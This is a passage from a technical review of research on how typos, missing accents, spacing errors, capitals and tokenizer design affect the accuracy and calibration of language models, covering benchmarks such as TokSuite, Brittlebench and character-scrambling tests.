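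Most of the French answers that flipped had small margins on the original questions, which is encouraging for anyone who sends uncertain answers to a person for review. But when a user makes a typo, a deployed system receives only the altered question, so it can't use those margins. The paper reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show how well confidence on the altered questions separates right answers from wrong ones.

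### A local change hidden by ECE

Calibration can worsen within one confidence range even when average confidence keeps pace with accuracy overall. Yu and colleagues point to Qwen3-14B's answers with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. Average confidence in this range was about 0.46 on both the original and the heavier versions, but accuracy fell from 50.91% to 33.58%. The model went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident in this range, even though its overall ECE fell slightly.

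This barely affects ECE because few answers fall in this bin. The two percentages could come from, for example, 56 right answers out of 110 and 45 out of 134. With those counts, the bin would hold about 4% of the answers to the heavier versions and add only 0.005 to ECE.

The two groups also don't contain the same questions, since errors in the text can move a question into or out of the bin. With so few answers, some of the difference may be due to chance, especially since Yu and colleagues chose this example from dozens of bins and give no interval for it. The example shows what ECE can hide, but not how often this happens.

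### When a misspelled word is worse than none

Yu and colleagues also tested whether altered words still help a model. They removed these words completely and measured how far the correct option's score was ahead of that of the highest-scoring wrong option. For Qwen3-8B, the errors in the heavier versions reduced this lead by 0.11 on average, and removing the words reduced it by a further 0.40. The altered words had therefore kept almost four-fifths of their contribution to the lead.

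The results differ for questions where the errors had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Removing the misspelled words from these questions did not clearly hurt any model, and it restored part of the lost lead in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Here, a misspelled word seems to mislead the model more than a missing word would. This is partly a selection effect, because these are the questions on which the misspelling happened to do the most harm, so almost any other version of the text would look better.

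### Why a temperature from clean text worked

Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on the original questions and applied it to the altered ones. This lowered ECE, Brier score and NLL for all six models at both severity levels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with BERT and Twitter messages, a temperature fitted on clean text had made almost no difference.

One reason is that the noise reduced accuracy less in French. BERT lost almost ten points of accuracy at the mildest noise level, while no model lost more than two on the French questions. Because confidence and accuracy changed so little, the best temperature hardly changed either. When fitted separately on the original and heavier versions, it went from 1.15 to 1.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 2.38 to 2.37 for Gemma-3-27B. The largest change was for Gemma-3-12B, from 1.89 to 1.81.

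The model's initial calibration also matters. BERT was already well calibrated on clean Twitter messages, so temperature scaling had almost nothing to correct. The Gemma models were badly overconfident on correctly spelled French, and a temperature that corrects this helps just as much when a few accents are missing.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an intermediate case, testing two decision models on text converted to capital letters. It used a histogram map instead of a temperature, replacing each confidence with the accuracy of answers that had a similar confidence in a fitting set. The table compares the results. The French rows are for the heavier versions, the BERT row is for the mildest noise level, and the ECE values for the two decision models are averages over several sets of texts.

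| Model and damage | ECE on clean text | ECE on damaged text | ECE on damaged text after clean-text correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, character noise | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.003 |
| Decision model, base version, capitals | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.091 |
| Decision model, fine-tuned Maya-v1, capitals | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B, French errors | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
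| Gemma-3-4B, French errors | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.056 | 0.186 |

In every row, the correction removed less error than the model already had on clean text. It seems to fix the original miscalibration but leave most of what the damage adds. The damage added very little error on the French questions, so the correction looks successful there. With capitals, which lowered the base model's accuracy from 68% to 50%, a correction fitted on the damaged text itself did considerably better (0.116 instead of 0.169).

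The type of model may matter too. BERT had learned a single task from 12,000 messages, while Qwen3 and Gemma-3 are much larger general models. No experiment has applied the same errors to both kinds, so this explanation is untested. In *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, Gasparin and Detommaso (2024) varied the severity of the noise for BERT and RoBERTa models trained on a single task. Their correction had its largest advantage over temperature scaling fitted on clean text at noise levels above the mildest, which fits the view that severity matters. They report ECE for these tests but not accuracy.

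Their method lowers confidence for inputs unlike the training examples. It measures the distance d between the model's internal representation of a text and those of its nearest training examples, then mixes the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for all K labels:

$$p(y)=e^{-\phi d}\,p_{\text{model}}(y)+\frac{1}{K}\left(1-e^{-\phi d}\right)$$

The constant φ controls how quickly confidence falls with distance. In one example, the model gives "sKmple in fo#m but r8ch with h7man events" the wrong one of two labels with a confidence of 1.0. The correction gives the model's own probabilities a weight of only 0.16, which lowers the confidence to 0.58. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, this method needs no clean copy of the noisy text, but it does need the training examples, so it suits classifiers trained for one task better than general language models.

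Using a single temperature for all seven French tasks also raised NLL on some of them. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reversed most of these increases. A developer whose users mainly ask one kind of question should therefore fit the temperature on questions of that kind.

### Restoring the text and rescaling the confidence

To recover some of the lost accuracy, Yu and colleagues ran the questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, before giving them to the models. They accepted its first suggestion if it restored an apostrophe or accent, or replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key. They then combined these corrections with the temperature from the original questions. The results are for the heavier versions.

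| Model | Accuracy gained by restoration (points) | NLL, no repair | NLL, temperature | NLL, restoration | NLL, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.63 | 1.130 | 0.927 | 1.132 | 0.920 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.21 | 0.806 | 0.645 | 0.801 | 0.634 |
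| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.897 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.592 |

Restoration recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B, and less in the two larger Gemma models. For several models, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Restoration did little to improve calibration. Gemma-3-4B's ECE was 0.242 without restoration and 0.243 with it, because the model is overconfident even on correctly spelled text. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 0.056.

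Using both repairs gave the lowest Brier score and NLL for every model at both levels of severity. On the heavier versions, ECE was slightly lower with the temperature alone for four of the six models, by less than 0.005. For the Gemma models, nearly all of the improvement in NLL came from the temperature. Restoration contributed more for Qwen3-8B, which was better calibrated from the start.

With Qwen3-8B on the heavier versions, restoration turned 83 wrong answers into right ones but also turned 52 right answers into wrong ones. On the original questions, it changed very few answers, and no model's accuracy moved by more than 0.06 points. A developer could therefore apply it to every message without first checking which ones contain errors.

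These gains come from a favourable test, because the rules for accepting a correction match the rules that created the errors. People also drop, double and transpose letters when they type, and the filter would reject corrections of those mistakes. Looser rules would fix more of them but might also change more correct words. Many French messages combine missing accents, missing apostrophes and typos, whereas the benchmark tests each kind separately.

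## The same misspelling under different tokenizers

In the French benchmark, typos did more harm than missing accents even though both altered the same share of words. Part of the difference may come from how the tokenizer splits the text. Tokenizers split misspelled words differently, so the same typo can give two models very different tokens. Three recent papers test how much this affects a model's accuracy or its output probabilities. None of them reports ECE or AUROC, so they don't show whether the choice of tokenizer affects calibration on noisy text.

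### From "doctor" to "doctro"

Most language models use a subword tokenizer, whose vocabulary developers fix before training. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes, each of which can store one unaccented English letter. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several tokens.

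A tokenizer usually splits text at spaces and punctuation, then divides each word into pieces from its vocabulary. Each piece has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training. The model works only with these vectors, not the letters inside a token.

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 has a single token for "doctor" but splits the typo "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model therefore looks up three other vectors instead of the one it learned for "doctor", and it probably learned the vector for "do" mainly from the verb. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the same typo into "doct" and "ro".

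The token-edit distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens, much as a word error rate does for words. For "doctro", the distance is three with Llama's tokenizer (one replacement and two insertions) and two with GPT-2's.

Spacing errors can break up two words at once. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" ("number of days") is two tokens in the multilingual model mBERT. Moving the space one letter to the right gives "güns ayısı", which is four tokens. One of them, "ay", is the Turkish word for "month".

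Tokenizers keep some misspellings as a single token. "Teh" is so common on the web that a tokenizer built from web text may have a token for it, and a model can then learn that it means "the". Common human misspellings may therefore disturb a model less than random swaps, but none of the three papers tests this.

A byte-level tokenizer avoids the problem by not grouping bytes into larger units. ByT5, a Google model, has a vocabulary of 259 tokens. It splits "doctor" into six tokens and "doctro" into the same six with the last two swapped. The drawback is that byte-level sequences are longer and so take more computation. ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while the subword tokenizers in the comparison below need between 1.1 and 1.8.

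### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

We can learn little about tokenizers by comparing existing models, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models, each with about one billion parameters and a different existing tokenizer. All 14 used the same architecture and the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. If two tokenizers shared a token, it started with the same vector in both models.

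The test consists of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Altıntaş and colleagues kept only questions that over 70% of the models answered correctly, so that any loss under noise would be visible. Native speakers then wrote altered versions of the 40 basic questions in each language. The result for each model is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy on original questions}-\text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}$$

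The table lists the tokenizers by vocabulary size. They are named after the models they come from, so the GPT-4o row describes a small model with GPT-4o's tokenizer, not GPT-4o itself. "All noise" also includes scanning errors, missing spaces and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Typos, English | Wrong keys, English | Deleted letters, English | All noise, English | All noise, other languages |
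|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 17% | 19% | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8% | 22% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 20% | 15% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 18% | 20% | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 20% | 5% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 11% | 24% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 8% | 12% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 11% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
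| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 23% | 20% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 24% | 13% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 10% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 25% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 11% | 18% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 14% | 17% | 16% | 16% | 25% |

Every model lost accuracy in every column, but the ranking changes with the kind of error. Comma's tokenizer did best with wrong keys and was among the worst with typos. Such reversals are partly due to chance, because the English part of the benchmark has only 1,180 questions, about 28 for each of 42 kinds of alteration. The difference between 8% and 17% may be only two or three questions.

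### Do whole-word vocabularies suffer more?

Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenizers that use whole words as tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise. With these tokenizers, one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces, whereas a tokenizer that already splits words into small pieces produces a sequence closer to the original. This mechanism is plausible, but they do not test it separately. They also report that neither vocabulary size nor the number of tokens per word explains the differences between the models.

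The figures in the table give the idea some support, though not for ordinary typos. The rank correlation between vocabulary size and accuracy loss, calculated from the published results, is about −0.1 for English typos, 0.4 for all English noise and 0.6 for noise in the other languages. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The paper's example also fits the idea badly. With Llama's tokenizer, the misspelling turns "doctor" from one token into three, yet the model lost only 8% of its accuracy to typos. Comma's tokenizer splits even the correct spelling, into "do" and "ctor", and its model lost 20%.

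TokenMonster, which has a small vocabulary built only from English text, had the smallest average drop in accuracy across all the alterations, including grammatical errors and mathematical notation. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is because it treats a word like "hello" the same with or without a space before it, while many tokenizers have a separate token for each. But the TokenMonster model was also the least accurate on the original questions, averaging 76% compared with 80% to 88% for the others, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

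The byte-level model, ByT5, was less robust than its design would suggest. It lost slightly more to English typos than the average of 15%, and its advantage on noise in other languages was three points. It may have been at a disadvantage because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma 2. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text and report that the pattern of robustness stayed the same.

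A spelling error can do harm even when it doesn't fragment a word. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models choose a wrong answer, although each word has its own token. How a tokenizer preprocesses text can also matter more than its vocabulary. XGLM's tokenizer first converts decorative letters, such as circled or double-struck ones, into plain ones. XGLM lost 9% of its accuracy on such text, while the other 13 models lost about 60%.

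Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model. They trained three models with Llama's tokenizer, and the average loss was 26% with 300 million parameters, 26% with one billion and 22% with seven billion. The one exception they name is noise, the category that includes typos. Larger models were more robust to it, which fits earlier experiments with larger models.

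All these figures measure accuracy. The program computes a score for each answer option from its probability, but the paper doesn't turn these scores into confidences.

### How far the output probabilities shift

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested 18 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on clean and damaged versions of 1,000 sentences from news, reviews, encyclopedia articles and other sources. One kind of damage replaced characters at random, and another removed whole words. For each version, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token.

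They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i after the clean and the damaged text, and m_i is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It is 0 when the damage changes nothing and log 2, about 0.69, when the two sets have no token in common.

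At a rate of 10%, character noise changes the token sequence far more than removing words does. The next table gives the token-edit distance divided by the length of the clean sequence.

| Tokenizer | 10% of words removed | 10% of characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
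| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |

The ratio of 6 to 10 compares character replacement with word removal at equal rates. In a sentence of 20 words and 100 letters, a rate of 10% removes two words but replaces ten letters, which may be in ten different words. The gap is much smaller for a single error. Replacing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and removing one word changes 1.0 to 1.7.

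Character noise also shifted the output probabilities more than word removal did, but by a much smaller factor. Before any retraining, the average divergence was 0.30 for replaced characters and 0.17 for removed words, which is less than a twofold difference, compared with a sixfold difference in the tokens.

Tao and colleagues also found that models respond similarly to missing words but differently to wrong characters. They attribute this to the models' tokenizers, which split the same misspelled word in different ways. Part of their evidence comes from sentence-embedding models, which represent each sentence as a single vector and give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. These models' responses to character noise varied by 14.2% overall, but by only 5.6% and 8.6% within groups that shared a tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer often have similar architectures too, so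 the tokenizer may not be the only cause.

The individual results for the 18 language models show that factors other than the tokenizer also matter. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, yet the divergence between their outputs on clean text and on text with character noise rose from 0.306 with 3 billion parameters to 0.350 with 14 billion and 0.362 with 72 billion. One possible reason is that larger models make sharper predictions, which leaves more room for a shift. The experiment included no questions, so it doesn't show whether the larger models' answers got worse.

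Tao and colleagues found further support for reading characters when they trained four models in the same way to compare sentences. CANINE reads single characters, while BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT read subwords. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean-text score for judging similarity, and the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing, all four did about equally well. ByT5 did not show CANINE's advantage with replaced characters in TokSuite, perhaps because the noise there was lighter. The four models were pretrained differently, so the comparison is less controlled than TokSuite's.

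### What a divergence says about calibration

A large divergence shows that the damage changed the model's probabilities, but not whether the model became more or less confident. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 on clean text. A typo that changes them to 0.95 and 0.05 makes the model more confident, and one that changes them to 0.58 and 0.42 makes it less confident, but the divergence is about 0.03 in both cases.

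Even knowing the direction of the shift would not be enough to determine calibration, which also depends on how often the model is right. Tao and colleagues mention calibration as a possible use for their predictions of the shift. Applying them this way would require questions with known answers and a measure of the model's confidence in those answers, instead of in the next token of a news article.

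A divergence near zero is slightly more informative, because it means the model's probabilities, and therefore its confidence, are almost the same on damaged text as on clean text. If accuracy is lower on the damaged text, calibration must have changed.

### Keeping each word in one piece

Byte-level models need a lot of compute because they run the full-size network on every letter. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) combined bytes and words to reduce the compute needed. Their model splits text only at spaces. A small encoder network turns the bytes of each word into one vector. The main network processes the sequence of word vectors and predicts a vector for the next word, which a small decoder network converts into bytes one at a time.

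This model still treats "doctro" as one word, so the sequence length and the positions of the other words don't change. The encoder can also learn to give similar spellings similar vectors. Spacing errors can still cause damage, because a misplaced space changes the word boundaries.

Neitemeier and colleagues compared this design with ordinary models that had a byte-pair vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. They trained both kinds on the same text with the same amount of computation, at three sizes from about one to seven billion parameters. They then damaged the prompts of several standard multiple-choice tests by shuffling, replacing or deleting 10% of the characters in each word, or by putting the whole prompt in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy with every kind of damage at every size. With capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

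Capitals are difficult for a subword tokenizer because "quick" and "QUICK" have no token in common. The rarer form often splits into pieces, and the model has to learn their meaning separately. In the paper's example, the hierarchical model continued "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" with "JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG", while the ordinary model continued it with "by John Updike". After "The quick brwon", the hierarchical model again completed the saying, and the ordinary model produced "-out of the 1980s".

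A tokenizer can also handle capitals more simply, by converting words to lowercase. TokenMonster does this, and its model lost no accuracy on TokSuite's capitalized questions, while XGLM's lost 32%.

The hierarchical models had an advantage in size. For the same computation, the largest had 9.2 billion parameters in its main network, compared with 7.0 billion for the ordinary model, because it processes fewer units per sentence. Some tests were also very hard for both. On MMLU's four-option exam questions, the largest models scored about 32% on undamaged text, so their scores could fall only a little before reaching the level of guessing. Neitemeier and colleagues measured only accuracy. A model that reads misspelled words more reliably could be better calibrated on them, or it could be right more often but just as overconfident.

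### Recovering a damaged word

A subword model has no encoder that reads the letters of a word, but it can still recover the word from its pieces. It has to do this for correct text too, because the subword tokenizers in TokSuite split 10% to 56% of ordinary English words, and the model's layers must combine the pieces into a meaning. The layers have to do the same with "doct" and "ro", which is an unusual combination.

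Tao and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that models do this. When a character error and a missing word changed the token sequence by the same amount, the missing word shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far. This makes sense if the model can often infer a misspelled word from the remaining letters and the context, whereas a missing word leaves only the context. It would also explain why a sixfold difference in tokens led to less than twice the shift in the output. But the study compared inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show in which layers the model recovers a word, or whether it recovers the word itself or just enough of the sentence to make a similar prediction.

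Recovery can improve with training. After Tao and colleagues trained a group of models further on text with character noise, the average divergence at a 10% noise rate fell from 0.30 to 0.17. In a separate test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify film reviews, with and without noise in the training examples. Training on noise raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% on reviews with 30% of the characters replaced, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 91%. The same method lowered accuracy on clean news articles by four points.

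Successful recovery could leave a model's confidence unchanged. If the early layers turn "doctro" into nearly the same internal state as "doctor", the later layers have nothing left to tell them that the word was misspelled. For an easy typo this is exactly right. The trouble comes when the recovery is wrong. A calibrated model would allow for the different words w that the writer may have meant:

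$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\,P(a\mid w)$$

Suppose a misspelling has a 90% chance of meaning one word and a 10% chance of meaning another. The model's answer is right 95% of the time under the first reading and 25% of the time under the second. Its confidence should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88. If the model discarded the second reading in an early layer, its confidence would be 0.95.

This is a hypothesis, similar to Yadav and colleagues' suspicion of stable misreadings in LLaDA. Training on noise might make the problem worse, because it teaches a model to produce the clean output from a damaged input. The retrained Qwen model was still 17 points less accurate on the noisiest reviews than on clean ones. Tao and colleagues did not measure its confidence, but if that had stayed as high as on clean reviews, the model would have become overconfident by up to 17 points.

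Fragmentation could also have the opposite effect. Unusual combinations of pieces are a sign that something is wrong with the text, and a model might learn to be less confident when it encounters them. A byte-level or hierarchical model that processes a typo without disruption would lose this signal, so it is unclear in advance which kind of tokenizer leads to better calibration on noisy text.

### How to measure calibration across tokenizers

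TokSuite's 14 models are public and well suited to settling the question. An experimenter could give each model the same questions with and without typos in a fixed share of the words, then record its accuracy and the probabilities it assigns to the answer options.

The experiment would need different questions from TokSuite's, which are so easy that the models with Llama's and BLOOM's tokenizers answered all 40 English originals correctly. AUROC is undefined when there are no wrong answers, and 40 questions are far too few for a reliable ECE. The experiment would need a few thousand questions of mixed difficulty, on which the models do clearly better than chance.

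Confidence computed from token probabilities also needs care, because different models' tokenizers can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. If two models both give an answer an overall probability of 0.36, but it is two tokens long for one and six for the other, the geometric mean per token is 0.60 for the first and 0.84 for the second. The second model would look more confident only because its tokenizer cuts the answer into more pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues avoid this by dividing the logarithm of each option's probability by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model. Dividing by length also pushes the options' probabilities closer together, so each model would need a temperature fitted on clean questions before the comparison.

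With that temperature held fixed, the experimenter would mainly compare how far average confidence and accuracy fall on the damaged questions, and would also report the changes in ECE and AUROC. To test whether fragmentation causes overconfidence, the experimenter could sort the damaged questions by how many tokens the typos changed. If it does, the gap between confidence and accuracy should grow with that number within each subword model. The byte-level model would serve as a control, because a typo changes only one or two of its tokens.

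The French benchmark can't replace this experiment, because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 differ in their training as well as in their tokenizers.

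## Typos, capitals and spacing in prompts to large commercial models

Most of the models in the experiments so far are open, so researchers can run them on their own machines and read their probabilities directly. Commercial models run on their owners' servers and are often more accurate, but they still lose accuracy when prompts contain typos. There is much less evidence about how typos affect their confidence.

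### Typos and spacing errors in Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests and gave them to six open models and two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They changed the words in six ways: adding typos, dropping common words such as "of", putting spaces around punctuation marks, inserting runs of spaces, splitting words and merging them. Other changes left the words alone and added quotation marks, blank space or extra text around the question. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions.

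By default, the program applies typos with a probability of 50% per word and 50% per character, far more than the French benchmark, which altered at most about one word in ten. It also inserts one to ten spaces after any character with a probability of 10%, so about a third of five-letter words would be split (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). The paper also describes these as extra spaces between words, which would be much milder.

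The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Typos | Runs of spaces | Spaces at punctuation | Split words | Merged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
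| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Typos hurt Claude Opus 4.5 less than they hurt any of the other seven models, but runs of spaces hurt it more than they hurt any other model except Llama 3.1 8B. Typos hurt GPT-5 as much as they hurt the small Llama model.

GPT-5 also lost 4.6 to 5.7 points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in correct English, and 3.7 points from spaces around punctuation. About half of its loss with typos may therefore reflect sensitivity to any change in the question, or some difference between the runs. Romanou and colleagues also limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, and with this limit it scored below Qwen3-32B even on the original questions. The figures provide little evidence of how GPT-5 handles typos when it reasons at length.

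Some of the loss may also be unavoidable because the alterations removed information from some questions. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged lost information in only 5 of 2,400 altered questions. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most of the remaining 6% are probably ones in which the experts found lost information. That share is substantial compared with a loss of four points.

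The largest loss the paper reports for the main tests, about 21%, occurred when the program put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The same change lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8.

Written reasoning helped Claude only slightly. In a separate test with typos, dropped words and extra spaces, Claude lost an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it. In the main test, it lost an average of 5.1 points from the same three changes, so the figures from the two tests are not directly comparable.

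Spelling errors in a prompt can also break the code a model writes. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, models copied the errors from the prompt into their programs. One wrote "i nt(numbe r)" instead of "int(number)", which cannot run even though the logic is right.

Brittlebench does not test capitals. Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work in which casing affected accuracy, and capitals clearly harmed the subword models that Neitemeier and colleagues trained. Neither result shows how much accuracy a commercial model loses when a user types in all capitals.

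### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also measured how often a model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a_i be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The variance of Y then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_i(a_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(1-a_i)$$

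The first part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. The second part is zero if the model gets each question either right in every version or wrong in every version, and it grows as answers change more between versions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. The first part is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance.

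Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares cover every kind of change in Brittlebench, not only typos. They are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

A model that gives every version of a question the same confidence can still be calibrated if that confidence equals a_i. But that confidence doesn't reflect the second part of the variance, so a user can't tell from it which versions the model gets wrong. Brittlebench records only whether answers are right, so it does not show whether confidence varies with the wording.

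### Adding an unrelated word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses for two smaller commercial models from 2025, but these came from adding one irrelevant word to the end of the question, not from typos. Under this "random perturbation", which used correctly spelled words such as "banana" or "quantum", accuracy fell by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and by 22.30% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

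The percentages are also relative. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, and Gemini's from 59.1% to 45.9%. Most of Gemini's loss came from grade-school mathematics problems, where its accuracy fell from 82% to 53% and GPT-5-nano's did not fall.

The answer format probably explains much of the harm. Shimgekar and colleagues limited each answer to a single token. When they let the models answer freely, the irrelevant word lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 76.2% to 74.6%, which may be due to chance, and Gemini's from 79.4% to 77.7%. People who chat with these models normally get free-form answers, so the smaller losses are more relevant to them.

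### Scrambled words and invisible characters

Some models can read text that people would find almost illegible. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, damaged GSM8K problems in three ways. They scrambled all the letters within words, turning "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" into "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". They made four edits in each selected word: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. And they inserted Unicode variation selectors, which take up no space on the screen, after every visible character. The first two methods affect only words of three or more English letters, so numerals stay intact.

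The models are open, but they include much larger ones than most of the earlier experiments. All figures are accuracies.

| Model | Original | Four edits in 30% of words | All words scrambled | One invisible character per visible one | Three per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
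| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 45.9% | 14.0% | 18.8% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only four points when the letters of every word were scrambled, but almost 20 when three words in ten had four edits each. Scrambling keeps all of a word's letters, whereas deletions and substitutions remove some. When Zhuo and colleagues made only one kind of edit per word, deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. In *DisCal*, insertions were among the most harmful errors, perhaps because they could add digits and symbols, while Zhuo and colleagues inserted only letters.

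The experiment also helps to separate the effect of changed letters from the effect of changed token boundaries. Zhuo and colleagues left the spelling intact but split the problems into single-character tokens. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. When they cut every word at a random point and then split each half into tokens as usual, accuracy fell by less than one point. Unusual token boundaries alone do little harm to these models. So most of the loss from typos must come from the wrong and missing letters, or from those letters combined with unusual token boundaries.

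Invisible characters lower accuracy more when they vary. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when all the inserted characters were the same, but 2.2% when the program drew them from the full set of 256. Both versions look exactly like the original to a person, so someone who copies such text from a website can't see the problem. Zhuo and colleagues suggest inserting these characters into online exams to make cheating harder.

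The models often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Qwen3-30B did this in 67% of its responses when the prompt had one invisible character for every visible one. Its answers were right 93% of the time when the clean version was correct, but only 28% of the time when it contained an error. An instruction to remove the noise raised overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. A user could check the clean version for errors before trusting the answer. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model was less confident when its clean version was wrong.

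### When typos seem to improve accuracy

In March 2026, a small informal experiment appeared to show that typos can improve a model's accuracy. The experimenters added typos to the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming test, and gave them to several Claude models. As the typo rate rose to 16% (enough to put errors in about half the words of an example sentence), the accuracy of Claude Opus fell by 9%, while that of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%.

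Haiku's accuracy rose with more typos because of how the grading program handled its code. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one response, and the program graded only the last one. With more typos, Haiku more often wrote a single block, so the program graded all of its code. Once the experimenters graded every block, accuracy no longer rose. The effect had appeared in two versions of Haiku but not in small models from other companies, and it disappeared on two tests without programming tasks. Haiku's responses also got shorter with more typos, which counted against the experimenters' first suspicion that harder text made Haiku work harder.

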